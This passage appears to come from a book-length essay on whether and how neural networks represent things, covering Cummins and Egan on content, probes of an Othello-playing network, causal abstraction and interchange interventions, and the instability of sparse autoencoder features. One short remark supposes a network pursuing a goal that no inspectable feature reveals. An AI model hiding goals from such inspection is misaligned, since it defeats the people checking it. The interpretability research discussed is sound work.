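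However, a model's task doesn't settle what it represents. A model that only predicts text might still represent the real capitals, for instance to imitate someone who is bad at geography. Williams proposes changing a model's activations to fit either the facts or the word statistics more closely, and seeing which change improves its performance more. The facts and the statistics sometimes differ, since "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". Yida Chen and colleagues (2023) carried out part of this test. They pushed activations away from a city's true coordinates and found that models became worse at naming its country. But they didn't test the rival correspondence with word statistics, and they scored the answers for truth although the models had been trained only to predict text.

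If such a comparison favored the facts, we could reject the reading on which the model represents only patterns of words, but closer alternatives would remain. People who rate answers reward what they believe to be true, and throughout a model's training the capital of Poland may have been the same city that raters believed to be the capital. Williams would say that the truth of the answers explains the ratings, but the raters' beliefs also explain them, much as both "fly" and "nutritious object" explain why frogs still snap at small black things.

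## How the choice of theory decides what counts as a representation, 1989 to 2026

Williams had to choose a standard of success before deciding whether a language model represents capital cities or only what people write about them. Anyone who looks for representations makes similar choices before examining any internal states. They choose which capacity to explain, and with it the function they take the system to simulate. They also choose which mappings from states to contents to allow. Their method also depends on an assumption about the form a representation takes, which affects what they can find.

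### Which function to explain

Cummins could explain how a machine adds because addition has a definition that doesn't depend on any machine. To explain thinking in the same way, he needed an independent description of the function a thinker carries out. In *Interpretational Semantics* he calls finding this description the specification problem, and thought it was turning out to be the hardest part of the computational theory.

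Motion has laws, which a program can simulate. A computer running Galileo's geometry would go from facts about a body's speed to a conclusion about how far it travels, and this would count as reasoning about motion. Cummins suspected that remembering faces and finding one's way home have no such laws. He compared them to clothes, an example he borrowed from Fodor. Clothes obey the laws of physics, chemistry and economics, and people have rules about what to wear for different occasions and what needs ironing, but there are no laws of clothing as such. Cummins doubted that anyone could turn the rules into a program with a person's good sense about clothes. Perhaps, as Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus had argued, experts in such matters go by examples rather than rules. If so, the upper span of Cummins's Tower Bridge is not well defined, and an interpretation has nothing to connect the machine's states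 to.

We could still define thinking by pointing at people and saying "whatever they do". Cummins thought that researchers who did this couldn't break thinking down into steps that a machine can perform, so they would have to proceed by trial and error, which took nature a long time.

Rapid trial and error in training has produced neural networks that recognise faces, although nobody has solved the specification problem. The same problem arises when we ask what such a network represents. Many functions agree on a given set of photographs labelled with names but differ on other photographs. Confusing identical twins is a mistake if we take the network to be identifying people, but not if we take it to be sorting faces by appearance. As with the adding machine whose wheels roll over to 000, the network alone doesn't determine which function we should assess it against.

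### Egan's two kinds of content

People who agree on the function can still disagree about which mappings count, as Cummins and the defenders of evolved function did over the rubbish-collecting robot. The philosopher Frances Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, distinguishes two kinds of content and gives only one a place in scientific theory.

One of her examples comes from David Marr's 1982 theory of vision. An early stage of the visual system takes the brightness at each point of the retinal image, smooths out small irregularities, and calculates how abruptly the brightness changes. Mathematicians call this function the Laplacian of a Gaussian. A simplified version, for a single row of points and without smoothing, adds the brightness of a point's two neighbours and subtracts twice its own. If the row is 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50, the four middle points get 0, 40, −40 and 0. The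 result changes sign where the brightness jumps, and in Marr's theory the visual system uses these sign changes to detect edges.

Egan argues that describing the filter as computing this function is the same as treating its inputs and outputs as representing the function's arguments and values. She calls this mathematical content, and it doesn't depend on where the filter is used. The filter would compute the same function as part of an animal's hearing, or in a world where light behaved so differently that the result didn't help with seeing. Similarly, the brain may plan a reach by subtracting the hand's position from the target's, and a sailor could use the same subtraction to set a course for buried treasure.

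When we say that the filter's outputs represent the edges of objects, we attribute what Egan calls cognitive content. She regards this content as a gloss, an informal description that connects the calculation to the capacity we wanted to explain. On her view, the theory can explain the capacity without the gloss, using the function, the steps that compute it, and some facts about the surroundings, such as that abrupt changes in brightness often come from the boundaries of objects. In poor light the filter may respond to a shadow as it would to an edge. Its arithmetic is still correct, and we call the result a mistake only because we are explaining how the animal sees objects.

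Egan uses a story about a textbook to show how convenience affects the choice of gloss. A visual mechanism on Earth responds to edges. On another planet, where light behaves differently, a physically identical mechanism responds to shadows, which also helps its owners see their surroundings. A publisher wants one textbook for both planets, so the author writes that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a property that covers both edges and shadows. Nothing in the science rules out this content, but sales fall because readers on Earth want to know how they see edges and now need an appendix to work it out.

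In her Brains Blog precis of *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), Egan claims that no special relation has to hold between a mental state and what it is about, that the same kind of state could have had a different content or none, and that people always attribute content for some purpose. Answering a reader's question, she applies this to a frog's internal state that correlates with flies, frog food and small dark moving things. A theorist may choose "fly" to explain the frog's place in its environment, "food" to explain how it survives, or "small dark moving thing" to explain how the mechanism works.

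Mathematical content has a practical justification too. Egan sees little point in asking whether a brain state really represents a particular vector, because we use the mathematics to describe how the system's states cause one another. In the book review *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, Orlandi (2026) explains that Egan compares this to measurement. An object with a mass of seven grams has a place on a scale but no deeper relation to the number seven. If we extend the comparison to the five-state device, addition modulo 5 and multiplication modulo 11 are like two scales for the same pattern of causes, and we can use whichever is more convenient.

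### The realist reply

Content can depend on a purpose without being made up. Whether a ladder is long enough depends on which wall someone wants to climb, but once they have picked a wall, the answer depends on the ladder. Likewise, the frog's state correlates with flies, food and small dark moving things. An explainer's interests can select among these correlations but can't add to them, so no interest would make the state a heron detector. The same is true of Cummins's targets. We can choose to assess the five-state device as a multiplier modulo 5, but it will then make mistakes under every interpretation.

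Realists about representation find this account insufficient. Frogs caught flies before there were zoologists, so their success seems to call for an explanation in terms of something that exists independently of observers. Orlandi asks why a mapping between brain states and a mathematical function should predict behaviour, and suggests that it does because the states really have content. Our failure to say exactly what a toad's neurons represent doesn't show that they represent nothing, or that the answer depends entirely on our interests. Orlandi also doubts that a filter in the eye and an identical one in the ear would be states of the same kind. Similarly, a barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on what it measures and where.

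This makes realism reasonable, but Egan already explains the frog's success. The mechanism computes a certain function, and in the frog's usual surroundings its output correlates with the presence of food. The realist has to find something that this explanation leaves out.

In a reply to Egan, Shea argues that her account leaves out why some outcomes count as successes, and he denies that the explainer's interests decide which correlation matters. Suppose a rat in a maze sees some food and takes an efficient route to it. One of its brain cells fires whenever the rat is at the place where it starts, so the firing also correlates with a small black dot on the floor there. On Shea's view, the cell represents the place because setting off from there in that direction gets the rat to the food, which reinforces the behaviour, while the dot contributes nothing. Similarly, an object's mass tips the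 scales and its volume does not, even if the two correlate.

This excludes the dot without appealing to anyone's interests. Shea concedes that some indeterminacy may remain, as it does for the frog. Egan had raised a more serious difficulty, which is that a system stands in many objective causal relations and a theory of content has to choose among them. The causes of reinforcement are facts, but so are the causes of the frog's present response, and those are more useful to someone studying how its eye works. Shea needs a reason to tie content to reinforcement beyond an interest in explaining success.

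Matthen's *Representationalism Defended* argues that content helps explain behaviour even when the behaviour fails. Someone who sees a ball cups their hands to pick it up, and expects it to roll if it is on a slope. They do the same if clever lighting makes something else look like a ball, because the visual system computes the same result and people treat that result as indicating a ball. If they do so innately, Matthen argues, the content comes from the visual system and not just from our interpretation of it. Egan could reply that the computed result causes the cupping, and that we need to mention balls only to explain why human beings developed this way. Both sides would then mention balls in their explanations, but would disagree over whether to call them the state's content.

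Another criticism concerns Egan's claim that the vehicles are real structures in the brain and that only their content depends on our purposes. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, reply that neuroscientists rely on content to find the vehicles. They look for a signal that correlates with something in the experiment, such as the onset of a cue, provisionally take the signal to represent it, and then refine their ideas about the vehicle and its content together. Along the way they may decide that the vehicle is a population of cells rather than a single cell, or the timing of the firing rather than its rate.

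Mace and Roskies allow that a finished theory might describe the brain in purely causal terms. Egan could therefore treat content as a temporary aid that scientists drop once the theory is finished. Until then, the vehicles a researcher finds depend partly on the contents they are looking for.

### The network that learned Othello

Researchers can record every activation in an artificial network and still face this problem. A well-known case involves Othello, a game played on a board of 64 squares. Players take turns placing a disc, and each legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe a 2023 study in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves from Othello games. The network had the same basic design as a language model, and it learned to make legal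 moves without receiving a picture of the board.

The researchers then used probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, did poorly, but non-linear probes, which can compute more complicated functions, recovered the board. Later that year, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes also worked if they classified each disc as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "theirs" (belonging to the opponent).

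The reason is a matter of simple arithmetic. Let *t* be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. For an occupied square, let *m* be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *c* be 1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white. Then

*c* = *t* × *m*

As in the staircase light example, the disc's colour depends on the product of two values, *t* and *m*, each of which is 1 or −1. The disc is black if they are equal and white if they differ. Suppose the activations contain *t* and *m* along two separate directions, and nothing else about the disc. A linear probe for colour needs weights *p* and *q* and a constant *k* such that *pt* + *qm* + *k* is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. For black discs, *p* + *q* + *k* and −*p* − *q* + *k* must both be positive. Their sum is 2*k*, so *k* must be positive. For white discs,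 *p* − *q* + *k* and −*p* + *q* + *k* must both be negative. Their sum is also 2*k*, so *k* must be negative. No linear probe can therefore meet all four conditions, but a non-linear probe can find the colour by multiplying *t* by *m*.

Cummins objected to interpretations that credit an adding machine with multiplication when the interpretation itself does the multiplying, and we might object to the non-linear probe in the same way. By that standard, the network represents whose disc it is, and the probe works out the colour. This reading also suits the network's task, because the rule for legal moves is the same for both players when stated in terms of one's own discs and the opponent's. But the result depends on which positions we test. If black were about to move in all of them, *t* would always be 1, *c* would equal *m*, and a linear probe could easily tell black discs from white ones.

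Researchers also altered the activations for a square to "flip" its disc. The network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, which is evidence that it uses these states. But on any given turn, changing a disc's owner also changes its colour, so flipping a disc can't show whether the state stands for "mine" or for "black". To tell these apart, researchers would have to change only the network's record of whose turn it is.

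According to Millière and Buckner, studies from 2024 suggest that the network has learned many separate rules for particular situations rather than a single consistent procedure for keeping track of the board. Some of these rules conflict, but the network seems to combine their results into a prediction that is usually right. There is no evidence that it plays out sequences of future moves to find the best one.

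Whether the network has a "world model" therefore depends on the definition. It appears to have one if a world model is a set of states that mirrors the game's structure and that the network's success depends on. It probably doesn't have one if the model must also be consistent as a whole. There is no evidence yet that it has one it can use for planning.

### Methods that assume separate features

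If researchers had tried only linear probes for black and white discs, they might have concluded that the network did not represent the board. Many current methods similarly assume that every representation in a network is a direction in activation space. There is good evidence that many representations are directions, but it doesn't follow that all of them are, or that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. Critics call these two stronger claims together the strong feature hypothesis.

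The hypothesis matters particularly for sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a simpler network that learns a long list of directions and rebuilds each of the original network's activations as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a direction and give that direction a label, such as "Arabic text" or "the Golden Gate Bridge".

Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes with six directions, so that its activation for a red triangle is the sum of "red" and "triangle". An autoencoder with nine directions could learn a separate one for each coloured shape. It would reconstruct the activations as well as the original six directions do, using one direction at a time instead of two, but none of its directions would represent red on its own.

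In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) discuss feature splitting, in which researchers find more or fewer features in a network depending on the settings they choose. Researchers have no principled way to decide between the resulting lists. They often see this as a problem to solve before they can find the network's true features, but Williams and colleagues question whether a network has one true set of parts.

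Labels based on inputs also suit some states better than others. Many programs contain a counter that records how many times they have repeated a step. The inputs for which the counter reaches 3 might have nothing obvious in common, although anyone who understood the program would know what the counter does.

A system may act on something that none of its states explicitly represents. A chess program, for example, might choose a move by searching through thousands of possible continuations. It must record the choice in some state, but it may have no state that represents the reason for it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described such cases as tacit representation.

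Tacit representation is a problem for anyone who hopes to prove a network safe by listing and checking all its features, because the network could pursue a goal for which it has no feature. It is less of a problem for someone looking for examples of dangerous features, who doesn't need a complete list.

### What machine learning means by "representation"

Researchers also differ over what they mean by "representation". Williams and colleagues note that people in machine learning sometimes use the word for any pattern of activation between input and output. In this sense every network has representations, even if they stand for nothing. Williams and colleagues reserve the word for states whose function is to encode information, and they suspect that researchers who use it loosely usually assume such a function too.

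Landau and Keren think one influential argument moves from the engineering sense of "representation" to a philosophical one. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that as AI models improve, they come to represent the world in the same way. To compare two models, researchers calculate how similar each model's activations are for every pair of inputs. They can check, for instance, whether in both models the activations for a cat are more similar to those for a dog than to those for a train. Huh and colleagues found that agreement increased as models became larger and better, even between image models and text models. They suggested that the models were all approximating the structure of a single reality.

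Landau and Keren object that this kind of agreement doesn't determine what any of the states stand for. Newman could have made the same objection, since a pattern of similarities is a structure. Some of the agreement may also be accidental. In a 2026 paper that Landau and Keren cite, Gröger and colleagues proved that larger models offer more opportunities for chance matches. When they corrected for this, many of the reported effects disappeared, though some more modest, local agreement remained.

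Millière and Buckner propose a way to test for the strictest requirement on a representation, that it can be wrong. A language model might continue "The key to the cabinets" with "are" instead of "is", and a probe might show that its activations indicate a plural subject. If researchers then shift the activations towards the singular and the model switches to "is", they have some evidence that it had misrepresented the subject.

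The same results also fit a description in which the model misrepresented nothing. Perhaps the state stands for the number of whichever noun the verb is about to match, here "cabinets". We can call the state wrong only if we suppose that its function is to track the subject, perhaps because training favoured states that led to the correct verb. Millière and Buckner accept that probes and interventions alone can't establish this, and that the standard of correctness has to come from a theory of content.

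## Testing interpretations of neural networks by intervention, and counting how many pass

Flipping a disc in the Othello network is an example of a more general test. Researchers propose an algorithm, pick out the internal states that are supposed to hold its intermediate results, change those states, and check whether the output changes as it should if the network runs that algorithm. An algorithm can give the right answer for every input and still fail, so the test can rule out interpretations that behaviour alone can't. In very small networks, researchers have also counted how many interpretations pass.

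### Swapping internal states between inputs

The method rests on the theory of causal abstraction, which defines when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more detailed system. Let *I* be an interpretation that maps the system's states to values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system under *I* if, for every input *x* and every change *c* that we may make to the relevant internal states,

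*I*(*N*(*x*, *c*)) = *A*(*I*(*x*), *I*(*c*))

Here *N*(*x*, *c*) is the state the system reaches if it receives *x* while we hold some of its parts in state *c*, and *A* gives the result of running the algorithm on the matching input with the matching change to its variables. If we change nothing, the requirement is much like Cummins's condition for the adding machine, in which both routes across the Tower Bridge lead to the same number. Causal abstraction requires that the two routes still agree after we interfere with the lower span.

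Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the idea with a tiny network that computes "and". Its inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ are each 1 (true) or 0 (false), and it has two internal units:

*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂

*h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

The network answers "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is more than 1.8. When both inputs are 1, the units are 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88. No other input gives a total above 1.28, so the network is always right. The proposed algorithm stores each input in its own variable and then combines them. Since *h*₁ depends mostly on *x*₁ and *h*₂ mostly on *x*₂, we might guess that each unit holds one of the variables.

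An interchange intervention tests this guess. We run the network on one input, the source, and record *h*₁. Then we run it on another input, the base, but replace *h*₁ with the recorded value. Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Making this swap in the algorithm changes its first variable from false to true. The second is already true, so the output should be "true". In the network, *h*₁ becomes 0.60 and *h*₂ stays at 0.94. The total is only 1.54, so the network outputs "false".

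Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the proportion of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. There are 16 ways to choose a base and a source here, and only the swap above fails for *h*₁, so the IIA is 15/16, or about 94%. That one failure shows that the algorithm isn't a perfect abstraction of the network under this interpretation. Researchers usually settle for a high score, because trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly.

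The algorithm is still in this network, but it is spread across the two units. The network's weights rotate the input point (*x*₁, *x*₂) by 20 degrees to give the point (*h*₁, *h*₂). If we rotate the activations 20 degrees the other way, we recover exactly *x*₁ and *x*₂. If we then swap one of these coordinates and reapply the original rotation, the network's answer matches the algorithm's every time. The reverse rotation is a simple example of an alignment map, an invertible recoding of a network's activity that lets us match parts of it to an algorithm's variables.

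### Two pairs of objects

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to a task that psychologists use to study abstract thought. Given two pairs of objects, the answer is "true" if the objects are the same within both pairs or within neither, and "false" if they are the same within only one. So A, A, B, B and A, B, C, D are true, but A, B, C, C is false. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, people and chimpanzees can do this, while pigeons and several other species have not managed it.

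The obvious algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, checks whether the second does, and compares the two results. It's easy to build a network that does this. *How Causal Abstraction* describes one in which two units compute max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁) for the first pair. Both are zero if the objects match, and exactly one is positive if they don't. So the two units together encode whether the first pair matches, and another two do the same for the second pair.

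Trained networks are usually less tidy. Geiger and colleagues represented each object as a random list of numbers and trained a network with three internal layers until it also made no mistakes on objects that weren't in its training data. They then looked for the algorithm's two intermediate results in the activations. When they assumed that each result was in its own group of neighbouring units and tried the possible groups, the best IIA in the first layer was 60%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

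They then used training to find a rotation of the activation space, without changing the network itself, and called this method distributed alignment search. With a suitable rotation, the IIA in the first layer was between 88% and 100%, depending on the size of the network and how many dimensions they allowed for each result. When they replaced the learned rotation with the closest mapping to individual units, the IIA fell to 73%. These scores are somewhat inflated, since each is the best of three searches and comes from the data used in the search. But the gap is large, and it shows that whether researchers find an algorithm can depend on the alignment map they choose.

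The test also ruled out a rival algorithm that keeps a record of the first object and leaves all the comparisons to the last step. This algorithm gives the same answers, but no rotation raised its IIA above 55%. The researchers also tried and failed to split the states that held the first pair's result into separate records of the objects. Those states seem to record whether the objects match without recording the objects themselves.

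In a second experiment, the researchers trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. For instance, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi". If the sentences contain "not", the implication runs the other way. The proposed algorithm checks for a negation, checks whether the first word implies the second, and combines the results. With a suitable rotation, its IIA was 100%. But this time, the states that seemed to hold the relation between the words split almost perfectly into separate records of the two words. A perfect score therefore doesn't settle what a state represents, since the test would have passed whether the states held the relation or only the two words.

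Searching for a rotation may turn up a match that training didn't produce. To check this, Geiger and colleagues ran the search on untrained networks with random weights, which did no better than chance at the task. The IIA stayed low in small networks but rose in networks with vastly more units than inputs, because these had more random structure to search through. They took this as evidence that the method can't create behaviour that a network of ordinary size lacks. The result also shows that a high IIA is weaker evidence when the search has more freedom. In 2025 researchers proved that with no limits on the alignment map, almost any algorithm will fit.

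### Harding's three criteria

We can learn what role a state plays by matching a network to an algorithm, but we still need criteria for when to call that state a representation. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Jacqueline Harding (2023) proposes three, drawn from the philosophy of cognitive science, which *How Causal Abstraction* adopts. The activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information for its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding considers these criteria building blocks for a theory of representation, not a strict definition, so that people with different theories can adapt them.

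The third criterion is there because we often want to explain mistakes. In one of Harding's examples, BERT judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation makes sense only if the model has states that represent parts of speech and can get them wrong. To test it, one could train a probe to find these states and then intervene on them. If the model uses the part-of-speech information, removing it while leaving the activations otherwise unchanged should make the model's judgements worse. If the model has misrepresented "waltzes", changing the state from "verb" to "noun" should correct the mistake.

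In the algorithm for the two pairs, the result for the second pair meets all three criteria. It always agrees with whether the objects in that pair match, the final answer depends on it, and forcing it to "different" when they match makes both it and the answer wrong. Harding's criteria help us assign content to a system's intermediate states, but they assume we already know what its inputs and outputs stand for.

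The third criterion is harder to apply to real networks. Suppose a network almost always follows the algorithm but treats one particular pair of different objects as a match. We could say that it misrepresents that pair, or that it perfectly follows a slightly different algorithm with an exception for that pair. *How Causal Abstraction* suggests preferring the first description if it is simpler, or if the larger system treats the result as an error and tends to correct it. The same choice arose with Cummins's three-wheeled adding machine.

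*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third criterion because a mostly inaccurate representation can still make a system reliably successful at a task. Cummins's field mouse, which runs from crows as well as hawks, is an example. But this shows only that misrepresentation doesn't always lead to failure, which is consistent with Harding's claim that it typically does. The paper also objects that her criteria apply to one task at a time, so a state that represents something in one task may not do so in another. This limits how much we can generalise, but a definition that covered every task would still need evidence from particular tasks.

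### Counting the explanations of a small network

Researchers usually stop once they have found one explanation that passes their tests. To find out how many pass, Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations. Their main example is a network that computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It has two inputs, two internal layers of three units each, and one output. The steps in each explanation are logic gates, such as "and" and "or".

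They tried two approaches. The first was to find circuits and then interpret them. A circuit is a part of the network that connects the inputs to the output, and it is perfect if it computes XOR without mistakes after we delete everything else. They interpreted each perfect circuit from the inputs towards the output. For each unit, they looked for a boundary that divided its activations into 0s and 1s so that the unit behaved as a logic gate acting on the units before it. The network had 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

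The second approach starts with the algorithm. The researchers took two sequences of gates that compute XOR and looked for groups of units that could hold each intermediate result. A mapping counted as perfect if its IIA was 100%, and they discarded any mapping that only restricted another to a narrower range of activations. They found 159 perfect mappings for just these two algorithms, with at least one for each.

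Méloux and colleagues also found multiple explanations in many other networks they trained, which had between two and five units in each internal layer. As the layers got larger, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. They left out networks in which they found no explanation. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect mapping. The figures for circuits are too low, because there were too many circuits to check, so the researchers considered only those that omitted at least 30% of the network.

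Training networks of a fixed size to compute more gates at once from the same two inputs significantly reduced the number of explanations, up to four gates. Beyond four, there was no clear change. The number probably fell because a network that computes more gates has fewer spare units to support an alternative explanation.

Other changes to training helped less. Training the networks to a much lower error on XOR only slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted, which suggests that incomplete learning wasn't the main reason there were so many. Adding noise to the inputs nearly halved the average number of perfect circuits, from 52.3 to 28.6, but each circuit then had about seven times as many interpretations. When the search started with algorithms instead of circuits, noise made no significant difference. Some untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate also had several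 explanations, so training isn't the source of the problem.

### How much of this is real ambiguity

The larger counts come from a weaker test. For a different XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. The first two differ only at the last gate, which computes "not *p*" in the first and "*q* and not *p*" in the second, where *p* and *q* are the values of the two units before that gate.

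| True inputs | *p* | *q* | "Not *p*" | "*q* and not *p*" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| one | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| never occurs | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two gates disagree only when *p* and *q* are both 0, which never happens in normal use. Chalmers objected to Putnam's rock on similar grounds. An interchange intervention can produce the missing combination by taking *p* from an input with one true value and *q* from an input with two. The output would then count against at least one interpretation. A further test could therefore eliminate some of the 45,543 interpretations. The 159 mappings are better evidence of ambiguity because they had already passed interchange interventions.

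Other differences among the 24 interpretations are more substantial. One unit in the circuit computes "not both" if we put the boundary between 0 and 1 at an activation of −0.003, and "neither" if we put it at 0.321. A second unit computes whichever of these the first one doesn't. We have the same choice in the staircase light's small network, where unit *a* takes the values 0, 1 and 2. It tests for at least one raised switch if we put the boundary between 0 and 1, and for both if we put it between 1 and 2. Only the first boundary gives a consistent account of that network's output, but larger networks give us more ways to compensate for an unusual boundary.

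Different locations don't always mean different explanations either. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they put the same algorithm in different places. But a perfect circuit is only a part of the network that could perform the task on its own, and 85 overlapping parts can each meet that description. These explanations conflict only if we also claim that the network actually uses just one of the circuits.

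When Méloux and colleagues counted interpretations of circuits, they left out alternatives that differ only in swapping the labels 0 and 1, which they thought would inflate the numbers trivially. For Cummins, such relabelling was the whole problem. If we swap 0 and 1 throughout a network, every "and" becomes an "or", and XOR becomes its opposite, a test for whether the inputs are the same. The physical facts fit both readings. Méloux and colleagues also assumed that the inputs stood for 0 and 1, when they might have stood for odd and even numbers or the positions of switches. Their results therefore concern ambiguity about the algorithm and its location, and any ambiguity about content is additional.

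When they started with algorithms, they seem to have counted some interpretations that differ only by a swap of 0 and 1 as separate. In the second XOR network, four of the 56 formulas they tried had perfect mappings, with twelve mappings in all. Two of the four are "at least one, and not both" and "not (both or neither)". Both occupy the same units, and swapping 0 and 1 in the intermediate results turns one into the other. The other two formulas form a similar pair. Without these duplicates, the network still has two algorithms and six mappings, but the published counts for this approach may be about twice as high as they should be.

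### From toy networks to large ones

Nobody can list every circuit in a large network. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network, with two layers of 128 units, to tell handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s. They made its final layers very small, searched only those, and found 3,209 perfect circuits. If the earlier layers contain even one perfect circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209, because any of the circuits in the final layers could complete it. This shows that realistic data doesn't remove the ambiguity about where the circuit is. However, the researchers didn't count the algorithms in this network, and the part they searched was as small as the XOR networks.

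The results from small networks suggest that large models should have more explanations because they have far more units, but fewer because they learn a huge number of tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept that their findings might not apply to large language models, but they think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should explain why.

Interchange interventions work on large models. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) adapted the search for rotations to Alpaca, a language model, by making the number of dimensions for each variable part of the search. One of the tasks was to say whether a price lies between two numbers. *How Causal Abstraction* reports that in later work by Jing Huang and colleagues, variables found in this way helped to predict how models would handle variations on a task, such as a change of currency. An algorithm that predicts behaviour in new cases is better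 supported than one that only fits the old ones. But researchers have tested only a few algorithms on each task, so we don't know how many others would have passed.

### Whether large models yield the same features twice

For large models, researchers have mostly tested whether the same method gives the same answer twice, which is easier. Sparse autoencoders are a good example because many people have hoped that the directions they learn are the features a model really uses. An autoencoder starts from random weights, but if the model has one true set of features and the method finds it, different starting weights should lead to the same features.

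Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that the random start matters a great deal. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random start. Because the features come in no particular order, they paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They did this once using the weights that detect features and once using the weights that rebuild the activations from them. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times and the paired directions were within about 45 degrees of each other in both sets of weights. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to a right angle.

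By this standard, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their features when trained on Pythia 160M, a small language model. When they had 131,000 features and were trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B, they shared only 30%. Even when the researchers trained nine autoencoders on the small model, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others. Many of these features made sense to people, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder gives a useful way of dividing up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model actually uses.

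The fault may be in the method, so the result doesn't show that the model has no true features. Training an autoencoder can end in many different solutions, some of which may be worse than others. The type of autoencoder also matters. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) that an older type produced almost no features unique to one run, but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

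Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders of a newer type on GPT-2, changing only the random starting values. About half the features turned up in at least 95% of the runs, and about a tenth turned up in 5% or fewer. The rare features mattered less, since removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many rare features as common ones. The rare features also tended to respond to superficial patterns, such as word fragments. More training reduced their number at first, but about 8% of features were still unstable after ten billion words and word fragments.

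Individually, the unstable features hardly ever reappeared in another run, but as a group they occupied nearly the same region of activation space every time, so they weren't just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the autoencoders find the same region but represent it with different axes. To check that this could happen, they made artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders reliably found the other 80. They also found the plane, but the directions they found within it had only about a one in four chance of reappearing in another run. For features like these, there may be no fact about which directions are the real ones.

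The same researchers trained autoencoders on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Hardly any features recurred across training runs, yet an automatic labelling method could still give many of them plausible descriptions. Recurrence is therefore much better evidence than a plausible label that a feature reflects something the network learned.

Similar performance isn't evidence that autoencoders have learned the same features either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B. Those trained on less data reconstructed the activations almost as well, but by a test like Paulo and Belrose's, only 2% of the features matched after five million activations and 29% after fifty million. In one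 case, with a different type of autoencoder, the procedure matched two features that were only moderately similar, one labeled as being about medical topics and the other about mathematical expressions and code.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a model may have a unique set of features after all. They assume that each of the model's activations is exactly a sum of a few directions from a long list, each multiplied by a strength. They then prove that no other list can do the same job with fewer directions per activation, and that any shorter list must sometimes use at least twice as many. (Both lists must also meet a technical condition that lets us recover the strengths from the activation.)

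The example of the coloured shapes, where the longer list used one direction at a time instead of two, does not contradict the theorem, which also assumes that every combination of features occurs and that their strengths vary independently. In the example, red and triangle were either present or absent, so every red triangle had the same activation and one direction was enough. If some were redder and others more clearly triangular, their activations would spread over a plane, and no single direction could cover it.

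Peng and colleagues also explain why autoencoders might find different features even if the true features exist. A small autoencoder has room only for the most common ones, and larger autoencoders should keep these and add rarer ones. They tested this on two models that turn texts into lists of numbers for search and comparison. About 70% of the features in autoencoders with 4,096 features had a match in every larger autoencoder they trained, the largest of which had 131,072 features. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. When principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data varies most, was applied to different collections, the results usually shared almost no directions and never more than 15%.

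This is good evidence that some features don't depend on the details of the method. But it covers fewer features than one might expect from the 70% figure, because the features that lasted make up only about 2% of the largest autoencoder. The figures also aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because Peng and colleagues matched features only by the directions that rebuild the activations. As its authors acknowledge, the theorem doesn't show that a model's activations are sums of this kind.

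Even if they are, the theorem identifies only directions and the inputs that activate them, not what the directions stand for. Peng and colleagues also point out that an autoencoder can't separate two features that always occur together in its training data, much as a frog's history can't settle whether its internal state represents flies or food.

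## The 2025 proof that any network can be mapped to any algorithm

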